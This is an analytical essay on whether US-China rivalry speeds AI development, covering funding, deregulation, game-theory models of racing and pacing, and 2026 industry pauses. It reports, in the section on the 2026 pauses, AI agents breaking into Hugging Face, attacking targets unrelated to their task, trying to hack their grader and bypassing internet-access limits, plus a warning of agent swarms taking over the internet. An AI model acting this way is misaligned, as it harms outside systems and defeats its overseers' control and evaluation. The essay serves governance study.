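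The analysts of 1958 had estimated what the Soviet Union could build, but many people took this as an estimate of what it was building. Qian sees a similar error in American discussion of China, where people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. A mistake about AGI could be even more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it believed the rival was about to reach AGI. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made.

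But the comparison with the missile gap fails in important ways. It is much easier to check China's capabilities today than it was to count Soviet missiles in 1958, because anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models and test them. Those tests put China months behind, so the gap is small but real, unlike the 500 Soviet missiles, which did not exist. But outsiders can't test what Beijing intends.

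Any error is also likely to be in the opposite direction. Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, whereas Beijing's plans make AGI look like a minor interest. If those plans are misleading, Americans who rely on them will underestimate China's ambition.

Missile makers built what their governments ordered, but American AI companies spend mostly private money and compete with one another. Many of them would probably keep building AI even if everyone agreed that Beijing wanted only better factories.

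## Does the rivalry make AI advance faster?

The rivalry between the United States and China probably makes AI advance somewhat faster, mainly because it discourages rules that would slow development. It explains much less of the spending on AI, because American companies pay for most of the build-out themselves, and the competitor most likely to overtake any one of them is another American company.

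Nobody can observe how fast AI would advance without the rivalry, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of who funds development, what reasons they give, and whether they made their decisions before or after the Chinese advances that supposedly prompted them. Governments competing with each other could speed up development by funding it, buying AI for their militaries, issuing permits faster and loosening regulation. The rivalry could also encourage investors if they expect governments to support their national companies.

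### Private money and public money

Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend more on AI data centres than any other companies. In April 2026 their plans for capital spending that year, meaning money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips, came to as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The technology investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives the companies' latest forecasts:

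| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

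Federal purchases are tiny by comparison. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports, while the four companies' capital spending in 2024 was about $250 billion. The data company Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, an amount the four companies now spend in less than five days. Military spending on AI has probably grown since 2024, and these figures would not include secret programmes, but the total would have to be many times larger to pay for a large share of the build-out.

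China's state money is harder to count. The largest announcement came in January 2025, when the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites this promise as a sign of Chinese ambition. The promised sum is about $28 billion a year, less than 4% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, and much of it is finance that borrowers must repay.

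Public money may still matter more in China, because its AI developers have so little private money. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion from investors, including its stock-market listing, when Transformer added up the total. But the Chinese government wants AI in the country's factories, so it would pay for some of this development even without the rivalry.

American executives give commercial reasons for their spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could meet. Fitzgerald also counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results, and found no mentions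 by Amazon or Google.

Managers naturally stress profit to shareholders, so this does not prove that they never think about China. But the commercial explanation is more believable, because a company may end up in court for misleading its shareholders but usually faces no penalty for exaggerating a foreign threat to a politician.

The rivalry could still make this money easier to raise. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the race argument makes the largest AI companies look too strategically important for the government to let them fail. Lenders who believed that would accept lower interest rates. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. But most of these companies are profitable enough that they could borrow heavily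 even if lenders expected no rescue.

Rivalry can also frighten investors. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that new American limits on China's use of foreign data centres caused a slump in Chinese AI shares in November 2026. Any boost to American companies may come with losses for Chinese ones, which would leave the effect on worldwide progress unclear.

### Permits and safety rules

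Faster permits are a more plausible way for the rivalry to speed up AI, because slow construction holds companies back. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion after outside suppliers fell behind in delivering data-centre capacity. The White House promises quicker approval of new infrastructure in its AI Action Plan, and in its advice on the plan, OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster.

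The head of the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds, has claimed that Chinese propagandists are trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. A permit that arrives three months early may not bring a data centre's opening forward by three months, because the project also needs chips, electricity and builders. A government might also want quick permits to attract jobs and investment.

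The rivalry has had a clearer effect on regulation. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson note that after Trump returned to office, he revoked President Biden's order that made AI companies report safety information, told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI, and six months later published the Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". According to the AI Now Institute, earlier campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill also invoked the rivalry.

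It is unclear how much scrapping safety rules has sped up AI development, since a company can report its test results without stopping its research. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead, which comes from having about ten times as much compute as China. If so, scrapping such rules would not add much to the lead either.

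The clearest example of the rivalry affecting a particular rule came in May 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed banks and officials by finding security flaws in widely used software, the White House drafted an order on testing such models. Companies would voluntarily give the government their most capable models 14 to 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Federal agencies would use the time to look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical services.

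On 21 May, Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He also mentioned the investment and jobs AI was creating, so China wasn't his only reason.

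The postponement lasted less than two weeks. By 2 June Trump had signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. This cut the maximum wait from 90 days to 30, which could bring some releases forward by up to two months if companies would have waited the full 90 days under a voluntary scheme. It would have less effect on research, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. A later draft order to create an organisation through which frontier developers would regulate themselves also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

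*Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) points out that many leading figures in this debate want to believe two incompatible stories: that AI is so dangerous that countries must slow down together, and that China is an adversary and America must develop AI as fast as it can. By September the heads of the leading American laboratories were supporting a coordinated slowdown. Trump refused, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to his view of AI leadership as a contest with China.

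If the companies really would have slowed down, the government rejected a slower pace that the industry itself had offered, and this may be the rivalry's largest effect on the pace of AI so far. Trump's allies, however, dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

### What changed after DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model could work through problems step by step almost as well as OpenAI's best public model, and it seemed to have cost far less to build. Because the release was sudden, it is a useful test of whether Chinese progress drives American decisions. If Chinese progress does drive them, they should have changed in the following months.

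The first big change in Washington came too early to be a response to DeepSeek's R1. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 was released, as his party had promised before the election. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, though Trump would have done so anyway.

The University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes three events in May: a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", an American ban on using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world, and agreements to sell American chips to Gulf states. The Gulf agreements could speed up AI development by adding data centres, while the Huawei ban could only slow it down, by leaving some buyers with fewer chips.

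Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called having a new competitor "invigorating" and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but the company had already said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January.

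The fears about chips proved wrong, at least for the following year and a half. The growth rates Fitzgerald gives imply that the four largest spenders invested about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of about $62 billion a quarter in 2024. But on 3 January, more than two weeks before R1 came out, Microsoft had announced a plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres. Spending was already rising steeply, so it is hard to credit DeepSeek with much of the increase.

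Some companies also moved closer to the armed forces. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance, the AI Now Institute reports. DeepSeek may have sped up this shift, which had already begun.

In China, Xi met the heads of leading technology companies in February, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The authorities also told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A week after Xi's meeting, Alibaba announced its $53 billion investment plan. Alibaba and the Chinese government both had reason to build on DeepSeek's success whatever the United States did, and Alibaba also risked losing Chinese customers to DeepSeek.

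The companies responded quickly to R1 more because of commercial competition than because of the rivalry between the two countries, which mattered more in the political response. If R1 had come from Paris, Altman would probably still have hurried, because a cheap and capable competitor threatens OpenAI wherever it comes from. But Sacks would have had a weaker argument, and the Senate might never have held its hearing.

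### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the lead on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Chinese models are months further behind, so an American company that paused for two months could expect to lose the lead to another American company well before a Chinese company caught up.

A company that loses the lead can lose revenue, because many business customers use models through an API and can often switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code and running some tests. Lower prices or familiar software can also keep customers, so they do not always choose the most capable model. But a lead in capability helps a company attract customers, whose payments help buy the compute for its next model.

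Investors also reward success, not just spending. In April 2026 Alphabet and Meta each raised their budgets by $10 billion on the same day. Alphabet's cloud business was growing quickly, and its shares rose by 6.6%, while Meta's fell by more than 6%. Business Standard reported that Meta had gained less from its spending. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that he did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow.

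By October investors were less patient with Alphabet. Its shares fell almost 13% in one day when its revenue and profit missed forecasts, even though cloud revenue had more than doubled. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, had shrunk 70% in a year to about $62 billion.

None of the four has cut its plans in response to this pressure, apart from the reduction that Microsoft blamed on late deliveries. Lee Sustar of the research firm Forrester suggested in April that the companies keep investing because the payoff from leading in AI looks so high. Frontier model developers without a large older business can benefit even more from being near the front. In April, Anthropic was considering selling shares at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and by November it had listed on the stock market at more than $1 trillion.

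Such valuations also help a company recruit. It can pay researchers partly in shares, which are worth more if it stays ahead, and offer them more compute for their experiments. Researchers who leave take with them their knowledge of what worked. In 2021, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's rapid progress left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

Chinese companies also compete in this contest, especially on price. But companies would still compete for customers, money and staff even if relations between the United States and China became friendly, and delays of a few weeks already hurt them.

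### Who promotes the race argument

If the rivalry affects laws more than budgets, it matters who persuades lawmakers that they are in a race. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines how the technology industry has used this argument. It traces the argument from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and advice to government, and compares it with the policies each speaker wanted. One of the four also wrote Transformer's article, which draws on the study.

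The policies vary widely. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, the California bill on safety tests. OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan mentioned China in every proposal, including one to loosen the copyright rules on training data. Looser rules might well help American developers compete, but they would also save OpenAI a lot of money.

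A study of this kind can show who made an argument and what they stood to gain, but not how often the argument changed a lawmaker's mind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* attributes the veto to the bill's far-reaching provisions. In 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to follow safety protocols and report catastrophic risks. Its opponents could have used the China argument just as easily. At most, the argument helped delay a California law by a year and weaken it.

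Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing that American-linked people and organisations were "almost entirely" responsible for creating and spreading the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this claim but adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. There is a little evidence of that pressure. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

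### The concern about China may be right

A warning that the Chinese Communist Party could control the most capable AI systems can be correct even if it is self-serving, and people who own no shares in AI companies can have the same worry. Feith, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, argues that the contest will decide whether AI serves political systems that restrain power or ones that concentrate it.

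Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also rejects the idea that lobbying drove policy on chips and AI. He credits technical understanding instead. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power would be central to it. By then, researchers had found that models improved predictably with more training compute. Buchanan helped make the policy, so he is not neutral, but his account fits what the government did. Its export controls cut Nvidia off from a large market, which would be surprising if American technology companies had simply been writing the rules. Some of those companies, including Anthropic, did want the controls, though.

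Dropping a safety rule speeds up AI just as much whether the official responsible really fears China or wants to please a donor. But fear of China does not have to lead to weaker rules. Biden's officials told reporters privately that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI, yet the same administration ordered American companies to share their safety test results before releasing their most powerful models.

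## When does a competitor have reason to slow down?

A company or country has reason to slow down if racing brings it more danger than advantage, and usually only if it expects its rivals to slow down too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make these conditions exact. In most of the models below, competitors can get stuck in a race that leaves them all worse off.

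### Two games that look alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once between careful and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one is first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c to account for dangers such as losing control of the AI.

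A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. A country's expected result then depends on the shared loss as follows.

| Choices | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

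With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country whose rival is careful gets 10 less by accelerating than by being careful too. If both are careful, they are now in an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. If both accelerate, that is also an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets only 10. Game theorists call this coordination problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

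An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to cheat even if it is sure that the other will comply. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs to be sure that the other will comply.

Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racing country adds no danger, so a country whose rival is racing may as well race too. They acknowledge this may be wrong. If the second racer added harm of more than 20 in the example above, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

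*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster has to be before the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to stop if its rival does. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, this happens once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. The threshold depends on whether a country would still build superintelligence after its rival had stopped. How bad it would be to lose to China doesn't change it, because a rival that has stopped can't win. But the worse losing would be, the more harm a country risks by trusting a rival who then cheats.

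One reader of the essay objected that leaders may value winning much more than this, because superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that the race is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals who repeatedly choose whether to accelerate can also cooperate by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side does so once. In the RAND model, this can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and that careful development benefits both sides more in the meantime than mutual acceleration does. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because both sides have less future cooperation to lose.

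### How much safety a team gives up for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice. Each of n teams receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

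A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds a risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, it keeps full safety.

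The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
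| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here, but adding teams can slightly reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a skilled team with little need to cut corners.

Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut safety. When everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as e. This gives some support to the people in Washington who told Qian that America needs a bigger lead before it can slow down, but it doesn't show how many months that lead would have to be.

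The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. This assumption fits a final sprint better than the last few years, when companies have adjusted their plans after each other's releases.

### Racing and pacing over time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg of MIT and Koh of Columbia University model two rival firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability A grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the highest AI capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

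There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time. The risk per unit of time is called the hazard, and it may grow as AI gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

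This example assumes that the hazard has the same value h everywhere above the threshold, with r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and time measured in years. If both firms pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. The present value of those profits is 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times the current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the hazard adds h to the discount rate, so the multiple is 1/(0.1 + h). Racing would be worth 10 times the current annual profit with no hazard, and 5 times when h is 0.1, which means a chance of disaster of about 9.5% a year. At higher values of h, both firms would be better off if both paced.

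Both firms may still race even when each would be better off if both paced themselves. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 a year, because each firm's progress hurts the other. But a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will suffer the damage from the rival's progress either way, so its own racing adds (1 − g)α = 0.15. A hazard of 0.12 outweighs the joint gain from racing but not the individual one, so each firm has reason to race, and neither can end the race by slowing down alone.

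This gives three regions:

- If the hazard is below 0.1, the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If it is between 0.1 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other decide which one they end up in.
- If it is above 0.15, pacing is still an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that keeps racing.

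Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same three regions exist when the hazard rises with distance, by replacing the rising hazard with the constant one that would make racing equally valuable. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so firms can get trapped over a wider range of risks when a rival's progress harms them more. Faster safety research lowers both limits of this region. If g were 0.8, pacing would become an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.04, since the firms would give up less growth by waiting for safety.

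A competitor's reason to slow down also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous and profits stop growing. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 0.12 would wait at most about five months for safety to catch up, and would race if it needed longer. At a hazard of 0.3, they would wait up to 2.3 years.

These numbers illustrate how much danger a purely commercial firm might accept, but they are not estimates of the real world. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is a hazard of about 0.01 a year, a tenth of what pacing requires in the first example. But the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg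 and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between a firm's progress and when its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm can pretend to slow down while it races, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lasting lead.

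In the middle region, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.12, the longest delay that works is about 2.4 years. At 0.105, barely above the lower limit, it is about six months. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay, and if it is below the lower limit, pacing fails even with complete openness.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made a race more dangerous, which is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use what they know to judge how much safety they must sacrifice, and nobody can respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so knowledge lets each one deter the other from cheating. Openness is therefore more useful once rivals have agreed to hold back than while they are still racing.

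Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for firms and say in a footnote only that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". A government that cares about its citizens' survival would count a disaster as much worse than lost profits, which favours pacing. It might also fear a rival's military lead more than a company fears losing customers, which would mean a larger β and a wider trap. Both sides would also have to agree roughly on the size of the hazard, which the model assumes they do.

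### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model countries directly. Each of two countries either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1. The model then has four variables:

- the capability gap between the countries;
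- the winner's advantage W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner;
- the cost C of losing control of superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

For two equally capable countries, their formulas give the lowest value of C at which a pause is in a country's own interest:

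| Situation | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps something (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, two countries would be in a stag hunt if both thought a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good. Each would pause if the other paused and race if the other raced. If they thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did.

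When one country is ahead, it pauses more readily, and its rival becomes the obstacle to a joint pause. The leader can probably win without taking risks, while the laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners. In the first situation, with a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses once C reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard keeps racing. The laggard does not pause until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader pauses too. A longer American lead would therefore make Washington more willing to slow down and Beijing less willing.

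"Moratorium" is too strong a word for the pause in the model, because a country that pauses can still win the race, though more safely and with worse odds against a rival that doesn't pause. A real ban would keep both countries from winning the prize, so the thresholds for a ban could be quite different. The 15% risk is also a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's order on safety testing, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

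### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The models predict this behavior for a company that expects its rivals to keep going. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

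A serious accident followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

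OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training in September, the company stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

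Companies can evidently slow down without an agreement, but these pauses are weak evidence that they can jointly control the pace of frontier development. When a company's agents break into someone else's computers, that company faces the lawsuits, investigations and loss of customers, so it has good reason to fix the fault whatever its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the disaster harms both firms equally. The August pauses also risked little, since the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks and a two-week delay would not necessarily end it. The September pause had no fixed end, so it potentially meant giving up much more.

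### The calls for pacing

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for help to slow all AI developers down at once. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could misbehave. Within 6 to 12 months, he warned, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps:

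1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

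Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators make cheating less attractive because they let rivals learn of hidden progress sooner.

The other steps conflict with the model over whether the follower gets to catch up. Amodei promised that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. But in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader lets the firm that is behind keep racing until it has caught up. A follower has much less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind permanently.

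Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what their rivals can see, which would make pacing harder to sustain.

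These replies are weaker evidence about the companies' incentives than they seem. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, every player prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so every player can sincerely call for restraint. The games differ in whether a player would also slow down once it was confident that its rivals had. No company was in that position in 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that the companies were then raising large sums to build more capable systems.

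Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. That is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, though it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

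Both governments reacted badly to Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he was putting the winner's advantage at 1, the value that leaves the least room for a pause. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America's monopoly. If Beijing saw the proposal that way, it had no reason to treat it as an offer of mutual restraint.

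The first step made the most progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, and the White House and leading companies had signed a voluntary accord that recommended similar measures. Limits on speed were still only a proposal. Amodei now wanted them in legislation, along with risk assessments, audits, mandatory evaluators and a rule against letting AI improve itself without human control. Such a law could solve the coordination problem among American companies, because each would know the others had to obey it too.

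Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged that a company has more influence over safety when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is thereby encouraging others to race to superintelligence, and that by Amodei's own account it could promote good safety practices from second place. Amodei answers in a footnote to his essay that promoting them from second place works to some extent, but less powerfully.

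## Is getting there first worth the risks of racing?

The case for racing is serious, but it requires either a longer lead than the United States has today or extremely fast progress once AI begins to improve itself. Opponents of racing are right that it could lead to a war or to an AI that nobody controls. They have more trouble showing that one nuclear power would attack another over a technology that doesn't exist yet.

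### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage.
2. China will try to build it once its leaders understand what it can do, whether or not America holds back.
3. A democracy would use such power more safely than a dictatorship.
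4. A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down for safety, and a country that is barely ahead can't.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to make a century of military progress in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

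The third premise doesn't require Americans to have better values. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots, which need not pose that risk, and so might rule forever. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it leaves room to correct mistakes.

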